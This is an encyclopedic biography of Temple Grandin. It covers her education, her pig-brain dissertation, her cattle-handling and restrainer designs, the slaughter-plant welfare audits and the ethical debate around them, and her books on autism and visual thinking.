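# Temple Grandin: animal scientist, livestock-handling designer and autism author

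## What education and academic career did Temple Grandin have?

Temple Grandin (born August 29, 1947, in Boston) is an American animal scientist and a professor at Colorado State University. People in the livestock industry know her for designing equipment to move and restrain cattle and for studying how animals behave when people handle them. Many more people know her as an autistic woman who published descriptions of her own mind when very few autistic adults had done so, and as the subject of a 2010 television film.

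Autism is a developmental condition present from early childhood. Autistic people communicate and relate to others in atypical ways, and tend to have repetitive behavior, intense interests and unusual sensitivity to sound, touch or other sensations. Some never speak and need care all their lives, while others live and work independently.

Grandin did not talk until she was three and a half, and before that she screamed, peeped and hummed when frustrated, according to her Colorado State University profile page, *Temple Grandin*. Université Laval's notice of her honorary doctorate, also titled *Temple Grandin*, mentions only that she did not talk before the age of two. Her mother found a speech therapist, who began working with her at two and a half.

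Accounts of Grandin's diagnosis conflict. Colorado State University says she was diagnosed with autism in 1950 and her parents were told she belonged in an institution. Other accounts say she was diagnosed with "brain damage" at age two, her mother first suspected autism when Grandin was in her mid-teens, after finding a checklist of symptoms, and a formal diagnosis came only in adulthood. Grandin turned three in August 1950, so both versions may describe the same consultation and differ only in what the doctor called her condition. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner had introduced the autism diagnosis to American medicine only in 1943, so a vaguer label would not have been unusual.

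### From the squeeze machine to a doctorate

Beaver Country Day School, near Boston, expelled Grandin at 14 for throwing a book at a classmate who had taunted her. Her mother then enrolled her at Hampshire Country School in Rindge, New Hampshire, which took gifted children who had not done well elsewhere. William Carlock, a science teacher there who had worked for NASA, became her mentor.

She had also spent time on an aunt's ranch in Arizona, where she saw cattle in a squeeze chute, a narrow stall whose sides close on an animal to hold it still for veterinary work. Carlock encouraged her to build a version for herself, and at 18 she made a squeeze machine that pressed on her body from both sides, which she used to calm her anxiety. When people at college criticized the device, Carlock suggested that she run experiments to test whether it worked. Her interest in pressure lasted, and Colorado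 State University's *Curriculum Vitae* for Grandin includes a 1999 paper on the effects of deep pressure on children with autism and a 2014 paper on a pressure wrap for anxious dogs.

Grandin attended Franklin Pierce, a new college a few miles from her school. The college's president admitted her without the usual high school records as a favor to the school's founder. She earned a bachelor's degree in psychology there in 1970, according to the Manitoba Co-operator, a farm newspaper. She then moved to Arizona State University for graduate study in animal science. She received her master's degree in 1975 for work on the behavior of cattle in different squeeze chutes, according to the University of North Texas' *Dr. Temple Grandin bio*. She had copied the design of a squeeze chute as a teenager.

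By then she was already working in the industry. The reference entry *Grandin, Temple* lists her as livestock editor of the Arizona Farmer Ranchman, a farm magazine, from 1973 to 1978, and as an equipment designer for Corral Industries in Phoenix from 1974 to 1975. She founded her own consultancy, Grandin Livestock Handling Systems, in 1975, and chaired the handling committee of the Livestock Conservation Institute from 1976 to 1995. She published her first two scientific articles, on cattle behavior and the design of handling facilities, in 1980. She finished her doctorate in 1989, in her early forties, after well over a decade of practice.

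Grandin recalls getting into the University of Illinois by calling Stanley Curtis, whose research she knew of, in *Temple Grandin’s mind is a gift to livestock and humanity*, a profile from the university's agriculture college, ACES. (The profile misspells his name "Kurtis" throughout.) She found the mathematics courses hard and credits good lab mates with getting her through. Curtis chaired the committee for her 1989 dissertation, *Effect of rearing environment and environmental enrichment on behavior and neural development*.

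### The pig experiment

The main experiment grew out of research on rats. In 1972, Volkmar and Greenough had kept young rats for about a month either in a group of twelve, in a cage full of objects that changed daily, or in pairs or alone in plain laboratory cages. They then examined the dendrites, the branching fibers through which a nerve cell receives signals, in the part of the brain that handles vision. The rats with company and objects had the most branching, and the solitary rats had the least. Other laboratories had found that rats kept with company and objects also grew heavier brains.

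In her dissertation chapter on the experiment, *Dendritic Growth in Somatosensory Region of Brain Cortex in Pigs* (1989), Grandin asked whether the kinds of housing a farmer might use would affect pigs similarly. Nobody had tried this with a farm animal. She expected the pigs in the richer housing to grow more dendrites.

She used 48 crossbred pigs, 18 to 25 days old at the start, in two trials of 65 and 68 days. Half lived in what she called the simple environment, a windowless building where each pair of pigs had a pen 1.22 meters square with a plastic-coated metal floor and no bedding. They could see the pigs in other pens but not touch them. People came in for ten minutes a day to service the feeders, and for about an hour every third day to wash the pens.

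The other half lived in the complex environment, where twelve shared a house with fresh straw daily and an adjoining outdoor pen. Grandin spent 15 to 30 minutes a day with them, petting them, scratching their bellies and letting them chew her boots. In the first trial she also gave them a changing set of objects to root and chew, including a milk crate, telephone directories, soda cans, ropes and a plastic ball. In the second trial they had only three strips of cotton cloth, which she replaced weekly. She left out the rat studies' solitary condition because she did not think the experiment justified the stress of long isolation.

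At the end of each trial, she examined the brains of six pigs from each type of housing, 24 in all. She stained the tissue with the Golgi-Cox method, which darkens a scattering of whole nerve cells, including their branches. Without knowing which housing each pig came from, she traced at least 14 cells at 450 times magnification from each of two regions, the visual cortex and the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. She then laid a clear sheet printed with concentric circles over each tracing, centered it on the cell body, and scored the cell by the total number of times its dendrites crossed the circles.

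| | Simple environment | Complex environment |
|---|---|---|
| Average branching score, somatosensory cortex | 55.70 ± 2.38 | 48.62 ± 2.38 |
| Pigs that touched an unfamiliar man within a minute (trial 1) | 4 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Successful walks through a narrow chute within five minutes (trial 2, two tests per pig) | 6 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five-minute intervals of pigs nosing each other, over 24 hours (trial 2) | 119 | 14 |

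The pigs from the bare pens had about 15 percent more branching in the touch region, the opposite of what Grandin had predicted. The visual cortex, where the rat studies had found their effect, showed no difference. In the College of ACES profile, Grandin calls the result "Backwards!" and remembers an adviser swearing at the news. The profile omits which region changed, so a reader would think the effect in the visual cortex had reversed.

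The brain result is weaker than the story makes it sound. Researchers conventionally take a difference seriously when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. For the raw scores, the figure was just under 6 percent. Grandin tried several transformations and reported the square root because it improved the significance level, bringing the figure below 5 percent. It fell below 3 percent once she had discarded misshapen cells. She disclosed all this, but choosing an analysis after seeing the results makes a borderline finding less convincing. Taken separately, the first trial showed no effect of housing on the brain and the second showed only a tendency. In the second trial, the complex pen held only straw and three strips of cloth, so the daily supply of new toys does not explain the difference.

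The differences in behavior were far larger, and Grandin based her explanation on them. A pig's snout is among its most sensitive parts, and earlier recordings had shown that it sends signals to a major portion of the somatosensory cortex, the brain's touch region. Pigs with straw nibbled at it gently, while pigs without straw rubbed their noses hard against the floor and massaged each other. When Grandin washed the pens of the pigs without straw, they chased the water and bit the hose. She thought that all this pressing sent unusually strong signals to the touch region and made its cells branch more, or else kept the young brain from pruning connections. Her direct evidence was thin because it came from three pigs that she had both filmed and examined. Among them, the more a pig had rooted its penmate, the more branching it had. She wrote that further research would have to verify the observations.

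Grandin concluded that the amount of branching in this region "cannot be used as a measure of environmental quality." She cited other examples, such as rats kept under constant light, which developed denser connections in the visual cortex while their retinas deteriorated. Her conclusion holds despite the doubtful statistics, because the pigs in bare pens were plainly more excitable and fearful, regardless of how much their dendrites branched.

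In the rest of the dissertation, Grandin tested cheap ways of improving barren pens. She found that hanging up cloth strips or rubber hoses, or petting the pigs for five minutes a week, made them less excitable. Cloth strips also reduced fighting when she mixed strange piglets. In one handling trial the enriched pigs needed less force to move through a chute, but in the next the untreated pigs were the easiest to drive. In an overview with almost the same title as the thesis, *Effect of Rearing Environment and Environmental Enrichment on the Behavior* (1989), she attributed the contradiction to a new manager and more frequent pen washing, which had tamed the untreated pigs, and to her petting, which had made the petted pigs so tame that they refused to walk. She concluded that a pig on its way to slaughter should be calm but not too friendly.

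### Colorado State University

Grandin joined Colorado State University as a lecturer in 1990 and has remained there since. According to her university curriculum vitae, she taught a one-credit course in livestock handling every fall and spring from 2007 to 2016, with between 26 and 63 students each time, and also taught animal behavior, ethics and food production in the veterinary program. She told The Rocky Mountain Collegian that she stresses observation in the handling class (*Temple Grandin receives CSU's 2023 Founders Day Medal*, 2023).

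At 69, Grandin spent Mondays and Tuesdays on classes and on as many as three graduate students, according to MEAT+POULTRY's *Temple Grandin*. She paid for their salaries, expenses and research herself, with money from her books and lectures. "Teaching I will do until I drop dead," she told the magazine. That year the university's alumni association gave her one of its six Best Teacher awards. The College of ACES puts the number of doctoral students she has supported at 24, and the Cattle Feeders Hall of Fame's *2027 Industry Leadership Award Recipient* reports that more than 20 graduate students have finished without debt. Some of her former students have gone on to teach, including Kurt Vogel, who taught at the University of Wisconsin and sent one of his own students to her for a doctorate.

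In 2022, Colorado State University (2022) listed her among its new University Distinguished Professors. According to the university's *Faculty* page, this is its highest academic recognition. Only a few full professors hold the title at any one time, and they keep it for as long as they remain at the university. She has also continued to lecture. In July 2026, at 78, she was the featured speaker at a conference for families in Parkersburg, West Virginia, where she urged more practical learning for autistic students, as reported in the News and Sentinel's *Grandin urges schools to recognize different minds, restore hands-on learning* (2026).

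### Honors

Grandin has received honors from veterinary, scientific and civic bodies, though the dates vary slightly between biographies. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards for animal health and welfare, honored her for work on welfare guidelines. A biography from Expo Ormstown, a farm fair in Quebec, dates the award to 2016, but 2015 is more likely. *The 83rd OIE General Session* (2015), WOAH's account of its May 2015 meeting in Paris, reports that the organization presented honorary awards for outstanding services to veterinary science. One of the photographs is captioned with Grandin's name, but the text does not mention her award.

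The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society whose members come from scholarship, the arts and public life, elected her in 2016. A press release for a later award gives the year as 2017 (The Dairy Site, *Temple Grandin receives prestigious 2025 AVMA Humane Award*, 2025). The university's president, Tony Frank, welcomed the choice of an autistic person for such a group (The Horse, *Grandin Elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences*). The National Women's Hall of Fame chose her in 2017, one of ten women that year, and the announcement cited both her professorship and her role as a spokesperson for autism (Purnell, *Temple Grandin added to the National Women’s Hall of Fame*, 2017).

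She received three more awards in 2025. The American Veterinary Medical Association gave her its Humane Award, which each year honors a non-veterinarian for advancing animal welfare. The University of Illinois Alumni Association gave her its highest honor, the Alumni Achievement Award, for distinction in a profession or life's work, according to the College of ACES's *ACES’ Temple Grandin honored with University of Illinois Alumni Achievement Award* (2025). The Smithsonian's National Portrait Gallery in Washington gave her a Portrait of a Nation Award. The other three recipients were the filmmaker Steven Spielberg, the poet Joy Harjo and the banker Jamie Dimon, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Meet This Year’s Winners of the Portrait of a Nation Award* (2025). The award honors "transformative contributions" to the country in any field, according to Disability Scoop's *National Portrait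 Gallery Spotlights Temple Grandin* (2026), and the gallery exhibited portraits of all four.

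## How do her livestock-handling systems work, and what did they change?

Grandin's equipment moves cattle by controlling what they see, hear and feel underfoot, so handlers need little force. She worked out many of the principles between 1973 and 1978, while watching people handle cattle and working alongside the regular crews at more than 100 ranches, feedlots, auctions and slaughter plants. She published her observations in 1980 in her first scientific paper, which she reprinted in *The Grandin Papers* (2023), a collection of her research.

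Cattle often balked, or stopped and refused to go on, at things people tend to overlook, such as a shadow or a drain grate. At one slaughter plant they walked in readily at night, when the building was brighter than the yards, but often refused during the day. Grandin gave more examples in *Welfare of cattle during slaughter and the prevention of nonambulatory (downer) cattle* (2001), including a paper cup on the ground at the entrance to a chute and a small chain swinging on a gate. In another paper from 1980, *Livestock Behavior as Related to Handling Facilities Design*, she wrote that existing facilities could make many improvements fairly easily.

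This balking is likely due to how cattle see. They can see almost all the way around themselves, but they probably judge depth at ground level poorly while walking with their heads up. An animal has to stop and lower its head to tell whether a dark patch is a shadow or a hole.

People often ask Grandin whether cattle know they are about to die. Early in her career, she watched cattle go through a vaccination chute at a feedlot and, on the same day, others go up the chute at a slaughter plant. The cattle behaved the same way in both places. The comparison was informal, but it fits her view that cattle react to objects such as a cup or a chain and don't know what lies ahead.

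### Flight zone and point of balance

An animal's flight zone is the space around it where a person's presence makes it move away. In *The design and construction of facilities for handling cattle* (1997), Grandin put its radius at 2 to 8 meters for feedlot cattle and up to 50 meters for cows on open range. Gentle handling shrinks the zone, and very tame cattle have none, which makes them hard to drive.

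The point of balance is at the animal's shoulder. To send an animal forward, the handler stands behind that point, at the edge of the flight zone, and steps in. When the handler steps back out of the zone, the animal stops. If the handler goes in too deep, the animal bolts or turns and runs back past them. Grandin considered this a common mistake, and thought cattle often rear up in a chute because someone is leaning over them.

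Grandin popularized these ideas but did not originate them. Her first paper cites earlier work on flight distance, including Ron Kilgour's experiment in New Zealand, in which bulls kept a fixed distance from a moving mechanical trolley and ran past it when cornered. She credits the point of balance to a 1984 book by Kilgour and Dalton.

### From the holding pen to the restrainer

At a plant Grandin designed, cattle walk off the truck down a wide ramp with shallow steps and into long, narrow holding pens. The pens lie at a 60-degree angle to the alley, which removes the square corners where cattle bunch up. The cattle leave by the far end, so none have to walk back against others coming in.

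From there a handler brings a group of 15 to 20 cattle along a wide curved lane to a round crowd pen, filling it only halfway. A solid gate swings around behind them, and the only opening they can see leads to the single-file chute. They must be able to see at least two body lengths up the chute, because cattle will not enter what looks like a dead end.

The chute has high solid sides that hide people and vehicles, which cattle would otherwise see because of their wide field of vision. Grandin compares the sides to the blinkers on a harness horse. Gates inside the chute have bars instead, because cattle follow a leader and need to see the animal in front.

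The chute is also curved so that the steer does not see the restrainer or the people around it until it is almost there. Cattle also tend to circle a person who enters their pen, and the curve leads them around a handler on a walkway along its inside. The walkway runs beside the chute, never above it.

The evidence for curved chutes is mixed. Australian experiments that Grandin cites found no significant difference between straight and curved chutes when animals kept moving. The curved layout was faster when cattle had to line up and wait, and with a round crowd pen it cut the time spent moving them by up to half.

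Floors need a rough surface, because an animal that slips will panic or back out. Drains should be outside the path. Cattle move toward light as long as it does not shine in their eyes, so a lamp should be placed at the entrance to the restrainer. After employees at one plant experimented extensively with lighting, 96 percent of the cattle walked into the stunning box without anyone touching them. Workers had previously needed electric prods. Machinery should be quiet, since cattle hear high-pitched sounds better than people do.

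Where space is short, the chute can double back on itself. In a 1984 trade article, *Serpentine cattle chute gives handling advantages*, Grandin described one at Moyer Packing in Souderton, Pennsylvania. It had two bends with an inside radius of five feet, and two people could drive 150 cattle an hour through it.

Much of this also came from other people. Her first paper credits the angled pens to research by McFarlane, the handler's position to a livestock consultant named Williams, and solid fences partly to a 1974 engineering paper. It also notes that Apache ranchers in Arizona had gathered cattle in round yards for a century. Grandin combined these elements into complete layouts with dimensions and drawings, and gave the drawings away in more than a hundred trade articles. Some 40 years later, the Irish Farmers Journal's *Ensuring safe cattle handling* presented the layouts to farmers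 with only minor changes. In *Practical Solutions to Improve Animal Handling*, the construction company Gray describes designing a large beef plant in Wright City, Missouri, by her methods and having her review the plans.

### The center-track restrainer

A large plant needs to hold each animal still at the end of the chute so it can be stunned, or made unconscious, before slaughter. In the 1970s large beef plants began using the V restrainer, two conveyors slanted into a V that carry the animal between them with its legs hanging through the gap. *Origins of the Double Rail Restrainer System* credits it to Edwards, Schmidt, and Willems and Markey, all in 1972, and calls it a major improvement on the older stunning boxes.

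However, cattle balked at its entrance because the narrow gap forced them to walk in with their legs pinched together. Small calves could cross their legs and fall through. The worker stunning the cattle had to reach across 40 centimeters or more with a heavy captive-bolt gun, which drives a steel bolt into the animal's forehead.

Many plants hung conscious calves and sheep by one hind leg before kosher slaughter, which does not use stunning. In the early 1970s the Council for Livestock Protection, a group of animal-welfare organizations that included the Humane Society of the United States, gave the University of Connecticut $60,000 to find a replacement, as Grandin recounts in *Transferring results of behavioral research to industry to improve animal welfare* (2003). The Connecticut researchers came up with a moving conveyor that the animal straddles, with its belly and chest resting on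 two rails. They built a laboratory prototype and showed that calves and lambs rode it with little stress. The council patented the design so that no one else could block its use.

In 1985 the council provided another $100,000 to build a working version for a veal plant, and hired Grandin. The main problem was getting calves to straddle the conveyor. Grandin put a fixed bar down the middle of the entrance and tried it at several heights. At 20 or 30 centimeters calves stepped over it to one side, but at 48 centimeters they straddled it. She also added hinged sides that a worker could adjust within seconds for calves of different sizes.

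The plant ran the machine at up to 300 small calves or 150 large ones an hour. Grandin watched more than 2,600 calves go through and never saw one rear up over the sides. Workers lost 126 working days to five accidents in the 18 months before the change, when the plant still hoisted calves by the leg, and two days to one accident in the 18 months after it.

Adult cattle were harder, because they are wilder than veal calves and the conveyor for them stood two meters above the floor. Plant managers hesitated until an animal-welfare advocate in Florida paid for a restrainer that Grandin could give to a plant willing to cover the remodeling. She made three additions for large cattle:

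- A solid false floor about 20 centimeters below the animal's feet hides the drop. The animal never stands on it, but cattle that can see the drop refuse to enter.
- A solid roof over the entrance blocks the view ahead until the hind feet have left the ramp. It does not press on the animal.
- Two rails at belly height center the animal over the bar while leaving room below for its feet.

In the finished system, a steer walks down a ramp with raised cleats for grip, straddles the bar and settles onto the conveyor, which carries it forward from under the roof. One worker stuns it with a captive bolt, another shackles a hind leg, and the machine releases the unconscious animal toward the bleeding area.

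Installers kept leaving out parts that only the cattle needed. At the second beef plant, welders shortened the roof and the cattle struggled. Grandin laid a piece of cardboard across the gap, the cattle calmed down at once, and the welders replaced the cardboard with steel. By 2001 she had found such parts missing in 5 of 25 plants. Adding a false floor cut the share of cattle that mooed or bellowed from 9 percent to zero at one plant and from 17 percent to 2 percent at another. Grandin took these measurements herself, but each compares the same plant before and after a single change.

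Cattle have since grown too large for the original restrainer, so in 2022 Grandin updated her instructions, *Center Track Conveyor Restrainer for Beef Cattle*, to make the system 15 centimeters wider for animals over 680 kilograms, while keeping the conveyor the same. She also warned that cattle may see some LED lamps flicker, and suggested checking the lamps with a phone's slow-motion video.

### "Half of the cattle"

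Biographies of Grandin often say that half of North American cattle pass through her equipment, a claim that goes back to her own estimates. In a conference paper, Grandin (1995) wrote that 14 large beef plants used the restrainer, handling "approximately one-third of North American fed cattle," meaning cattle fattened for beef. By the time she gave a lecture in 2001, 26 plants used it, some of them in Australia. In the version published in 2003, she wrote, "Half of the cattle in the US and Canada are handled in this system," referring to cattle going to slaughter. She cited no source for the figure.

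The claim is plausible. In audits from 1999 to 2002, 20 of 66 American beef plants had the restrainer, and all 20 killed at least 100 cattle an hour. But the claim covers only one machine, used at slaughter, around 2001. American Humane's *Temple Grandin, MS, PhD* stays close to it, saying "almost half" and naming the restrainer. Western Livestock Journal's *Women leaders* makes a different claim, that over a third of the country's cattle and hogs go through "facilities Grandin designed." Credit for the restrainer also belongs partly to the Connecticut team.

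### What equipment could not fix

As a young designer, Grandin thought that better equipment would solve all the problems. She now calls this a common mistake and writes that good equipment makes handling easier but "does not replace management." Some plants that bought her systems wrecked them. At one plant she showed that quiet handling saved $500 to $1,000 a day, but the workers went back to their old ways after she left.

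Some cattle were also too excitable for any equipment. In 1995 Grandin described animals that panicked in her own restrainer. She argued that redesigning it would treat a symptom, and that breeders needed to select calmer cattle. In *Feedlot Cattle with Calm Temperaments Have Higher Average Daily Gains*, Voisinet, Grandin and colleagues (1997) gave breeders a financial reason to do so when they reported that calmer cattle gained weight faster.

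The researchers scored 436 cattle at Colorado feedlots on a scale from 1 (stood calmly in a weighing crate) to 5 (reared or struggled violently). They compared the scores with weight gain, adjusting for breed, sex, sire and fatness. Among the 124 steers with no Brahman ancestry, the calmest gained 1.38 kilograms a day, those scoring 2 gained 1.29, and those scoring 3, the most excitable in that group, gained 1.19.

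The pattern was weaker in Brahman crosses, which are more excitable. Their gains fell from 1.07 kilograms at a score of 2 to 0.97 at a score of 5. The calmest crosses gained the least, at 0.75 kilograms, but there were only four of them. A second observer, who scored 304 of the crosses in a squeeze chute, also found that calmer animals gained more. SDSU Extension's *Do Temperament and Breed Type Play a Role in Feeding Efficiency* reports a 12 percent gap between calm and excitable heifers.

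Voisinet and colleagues showed that calm cattle grow faster, but they did not vary the handling, so their study does not show that gentle handling makes a given animal grow faster. They left the mechanism to later research.

### Scoring slaughter plants

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked Grandin to survey slaughter plants and find a way to assess them more objectively than by giving her opinion. She visited 24 plants and developed the scoring system that became her welfare audit. *Objective scoring of animal handling and stunning practices at slaughter plants* (1998) describes the system.

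An auditor watches 100 animals, or fewer at a slow plant, and answers yes or no for each one. To pass, a beef plant had to meet these marks when restaurant companies adopted the system:

- at least 95 percent of cattle stunned with one shot;
- 100 percent unconscious when hanging on the rail where they bleed;
- no more than 3 percent mooing or bellowing during handling and stunning;
- at least 75 percent moved without an electric prod.

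Auditors also count slips and falls. Mooing matters because it is an easy way to detect distress. Among 1,125 cattle that Grandin observed, 98 percent of the vocalizations during handling had an obvious cause, such as a prod, a missed shot, a slip or too much pressure from a restrainer.

She prefers counting outcomes to writing rules about equipment or conduct, and compares this to traffic law. Police can measure speed, but "handle cattle properly" means different things to different people. Plants can also choose how to fix a problem, and the fix is usually cheap. All but two of 46 plants met the standards without large investments, mostly by adding lamps, non-slip flooring or panels to block the animals' view.

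The scores had little effect until a customer demanded them. McDonald's had spent years suing two activists over a pamphlet accusing it of animal cruelty, among other things, and hired Grandin to help repair its image, according to National Geographic's *Temple Grandin Killing Them Softly at Slaughterhouses for 30 Years*. McDonald's began auditing its suppliers in 1999, and Wendy's and Burger King followed. When McDonald's dropped a major beef plant that year, other plant managers noticed.

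*Maintenance of good animal welfare standards in beef slaughter plants* (Grandin, 2005) compiles four years of results from 66 plants. *Progress and challenges in animal handling and slaughter in the U.S.* gives the 1996 average for first-shot stunning.

| Beef plants | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants visited | 10 or 11 | 41 | 57 |
| Plants stunning at least 95% with one shot | 3 of 10 | 37 of 41 | not given |
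| Average stunned with one shot | 89.5% | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Average vocalizing | 7.7% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Vocalizing at the worst plant | 32% | 17% | 6% |
| Average moved with an electric prod | not given | 28.6% | 21.3% |

The records differ slightly, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. Grandin's 1998 paper reports that 4 of 11 beef plants met the stunning standard in 1996, and her 2003 paper lists 48 plants audited in 1999.

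This before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the audits caused the improvement. It had no group of unaudited plants for comparison, and the few plants in the 1996 baseline may not have been typical. Plants that lost their contracts dropped out of the later figures, which would raise the averages. Workers may also behave better while an auditor is watching. Grandin designed the measure, collected the baseline data, trained the auditors and inspected 27 of the 41 plants herself in 1999.

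Still, the audits are the most likely explanation. The change was large and came within about three years, mainly because plants began maintaining the stunning guns they had neglected. Plants outside the program had not all improved on their own. When four beef plants entered it for the first time in 2002, three failed. One, with a broken gun and an untrained operator, stunned only 19 percent of its cattle with the first shot. The later figures are harder to credit to the restaurants alone, because the USDA also stepped up its enforcement in those years.

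The same data support Grandin's change of mind about equipment. Plants with ordinary stunning boxes, V restrainers and center-track restrainers all averaged about 97 percent on stunning. But her center-track restrainer had the fewest vocalizing cattle, 1.1 percent compared with 2.5 percent for each of the others.

According to *Auditing animal welfare and making practical improvements*, later versions of the audit added a list of banned practices that automatically fail a plant, and 23 plants installed cameras so that outside auditors could score them over the internet at random times. These random checks partly address the worry that workers behave well only during a visit.

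### The dispute over humane slaughter

Grandin believes that eating animals is ethical if they have a decent life and a painless death. She traces this view to the start of her career in Arizona. Handling was atrocious, but the cattle in the dry feedlots had shade and clean pens, and a few good managers convinced her that the rest of the industry could improve. She writes that she might have become an activist if she had first seen filthy, muddy pens.

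Many animal advocates oppose even painless slaughter, arguing that a cow has an interest in going on living. The legal scholar Gary Francione also argues that Grandin's work helps companies exploit animals more efficiently, and the group Farm Sanctuary has complained that the industry cites such voluntary programs to fend off new laws.

The philosopher Andy Lamey takes a position between the two, arguing that Grandin's methods have reduced the suffering of millions of animals and that this is a real moral gain. Nearly all of those animals would otherwise have been slaughtered more roughly, since only about 1 percent of Americans eat no meat. He thinks that even if her reforms had kept that share from doubling, the benefit to the animals people were going to eat anyway would outweigh the loss.

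Lamey thinks her defense of meat fails, though. He finds four arguments for it in her writings. The first, which she takes from the writer Stephen Budiansky, is that cattle and people evolved together, so farm animals now depend on us and benefit from the arrangement, in part because they have an easier death than they would in the wild. Lamey replies that the origin of a practice does not oblige anyone to continue it, and that people could keep domestic animals without eating them.

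Her second argument is that humans evolved to eat both plants and meat, and that she felt ill on a vegetarian diet. Lamey answers that people can be able to digest meat without needing it, and cites dietitians' associations that consider well-planned vegan diets healthy. Third, Grandin suggests that people instinctively protect their own species. Lamey replies that anger is also instinctive, and we do not think that justifies acting on it. Finally, she has written that slaughter done with ritual respect can teach people the value of life, which Lamey thinks they can learn in other ways. He concludes that she should defend humane slaughter as a compromise in a world that eats meat, and stop presenting it as better than veganism.

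Lamey also objects to the 95 percent mark because it accepts that some animals will suffer, while American law has in principle required unconsciousness before slaughter since 1958. Grandin answers that perfection is impossible and that a standard which plants can measure does more good. Her audit requires every animal to be unconscious on the rail, and workers immediately stun an animal again if the first shot fails. But a missed shot still hurts, so some cattle in plants that pass the audit do not get the painless death that Grandin herself uses as the test.

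The audit covers an animal's last hours, so it mostly leaves out the other half of her test, a decent life. In 2001 Grandin cited surveys in which the share of worn-out dairy cows reaching slaughter with arthritic joints rose from 4.7 percent in 1993 to 14.5 percent in 1999. She blamed dairy breeders who selected for milk at the expense of their cows.

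## What do her books say about autism and animal minds, and how well do the claims hold up?

Grandin has written four popular books about how she thinks and who else thinks that way. Two more are about the minds and feelings of animals, which she long believed her autism helped her understand. Her description of her own mind has held up better than the generalizations she drew from it, several of which she has corrected.

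### An account from the inside

Grandin wrote the memoir *Emergence: Labeled Autistic* (1986) with Margaret Scariano. Its main point is that a child diagnosed with autism could grow up to have a career and live independently. At the time, Grandin called herself a recovered autistic. She later dropped the phrase because she decided she was still autistic and had learned to adapt to other people.

Until then, doctors, researchers and parents had written nearly all books on autism. The neurologist Oliver Sacks called hers "unprecedented because there had never before been an inside narrative of autism," a line that the University of Colorado Boulder's *Dr. Temple Grandin biography* quotes from his foreword to Grandin's *Thinking in Pictures*. He also called it "unthinkable," because doctors had taught for decades that autistic people had no inner life, or none they could express.

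Parents had practical reasons to want such an account. When Grandin first spoke at an Autism Society of America conference in the 1980s, parents asked her why their children spun around, covered their ears or avoided looking at them. She could tell them from experience what it was like to be extremely sensitive to sound.

Sacks profiled her in The New Yorker in 1993, and the profile became the title essay of his book *An Anthropologist on Mars* (1995). The title is Grandin's description of how she feels among people who are not autistic. Readers could now compare her memoir with a neurologist's observations, and the book made her known well beyond the autism community.

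### From one kind of thinker to three

In *Thinking in Pictures* (1995), Grandin's central claim is that she thinks in images and that words are like a second language to her. The word "under," on its own, makes her picture children crouching beneath cafeteria tables during an air-raid drill at her elementary school. She finds some philosophy books incomprehensible because they give her nothing to picture.

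Her main example of visual thinking is a dip vat she designed for a feedlot in Arizona in the late 1970s. A dip vat is a long, deep pool of pesticide that kills ticks and lice on cattle as they swim through it. In older vats the cattle slid in down a slick concrete slope, and some panicked, flipped over and drowned. Grandin combined remembered images of a vat in Yuma, a portable vat from a magazine and the entrance ramp of a restrainer at a meat plant, then pictured cattle moving through the design. Her ramp had deep grooves for footing and ended in a drop hidden below the surface, so an animal stepped out and fell in quietly.

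The cowboys distrusted the ramp and covered it with a metal sheet, and two cattle drowned on the first day. Once Grandin made them remove the sheet, the cattle went in calmly. Imagery clearly helped her as a designer, but she had also collected the published information on dip vats and spent six years studying how cattle see, so the story does not show how much of the success came from thinking in pictures.

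Grandin has since said that she used to believe all autistic people were visual thinkers. What she published in 1995 was more careful. The original text, which she left unchanged when she added updates for the expanded edition, includes the statement that "not all people with autism are highly visual thinkers." She did claim that most autistic adults who could explain their thinking thought in images. In the update, Grandin (2006) withdrew that too. After talking to hundreds of autistic people and their families, she described three kinds of thinker, and added that some people combine them:

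- Visual thinkers, like her, think in photograph-like images. They are often good at drawing and building things, and she found algebra impossible.
- Music and math thinkers think in patterns, and often excel at chess or computer programming.
- Verbal logic thinkers think in words. Many love history, foreign languages or sports scores, and draw poorly.

She no longer claimed that all autistic people think in pictures, but she still thought that they all start from details and assemble them into concepts.

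Grandin asks other people about church steeples to find out how they think. She first asked about their homes and pets, then about toasters and ice cream cones, but almost everyone described these in visual detail. She suspected the objects were too familiar, so she looked for something people know but seldom pay attention to.

In the opening chapter of *Visual Thinking* (2022), excerpted as Jellybooks' *What Is Visual Thinking?*, Grandin describes what different people see when they think of a steeple. People at the verbal end of the range see little more than two vague lines in an inverted V. Many others picture a generic New England steeple, put together from churches they have seen in life or in films. Visual thinkers describe particular steeples and often name the churches. Grandin, a visual thinker herself, sees many specific steeples, "like a series of slides projected on a screen,"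 as she wrote in *Temple Grandin on a New Approach for Thinking About Thinking*.

The three answers fall on a single scale, from very specific images to hardly any, so they do not match the three kinds of thinker. No answer is specific to people who think in patterns. Grandin reports no counts in the chapter, so the question works better as an illustration than as evidence of how many people think each way.

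### Object and spatial visualizers

Grandin wrote *The Autistic Brain* (2013) with the science writer Richard Panek. They review research on brain scans and genes, and argue that autism varies so much that parents and teachers should focus on each person's strengths instead of the label. Grandin also gives two of her three types of thinker a better-tested basis. She now calls herself an object visualizer, someone who thinks in detailed, photograph-like images, and calls pattern thinkers spatial visualizers. She came up with the categories on her own and later found research that supported them, according to KCRW, a radio station that interviewed her.

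Most of that research goes back to the psychologist Maria Kozhevnikov. Psychologists had long divided people into visualizers and verbalizers, and she proposed dividing the visualizers into two groups. In a study listed in Rutgers University's *List of Past Events* (2003), she gave 118 people a questionnaire and a set of imagery, spatial and verbal tests. One group of visualizers did better than average at tasks such as recognizing a degraded picture, but worse than average at rotating shapes in their minds. Another group had the opposite strengths. Kozhevnikov, Kosslyn and Shephard reported in *Spatial versus object visualizers* (2005) that verbalizers typically scored in between on imagery tasks.

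Grandin and Panek tried two such tests on themselves. In the paper-folding test, the test-taker sees a folded sheet with a hole punched through it and works out where the holes will be when the sheet is unfolded. In the grain resolution test, the test-taker decides which of two named things is finer, such as a pile of salt or a heap of poppy seeds. Panek did much better on the first and Grandin on the second.

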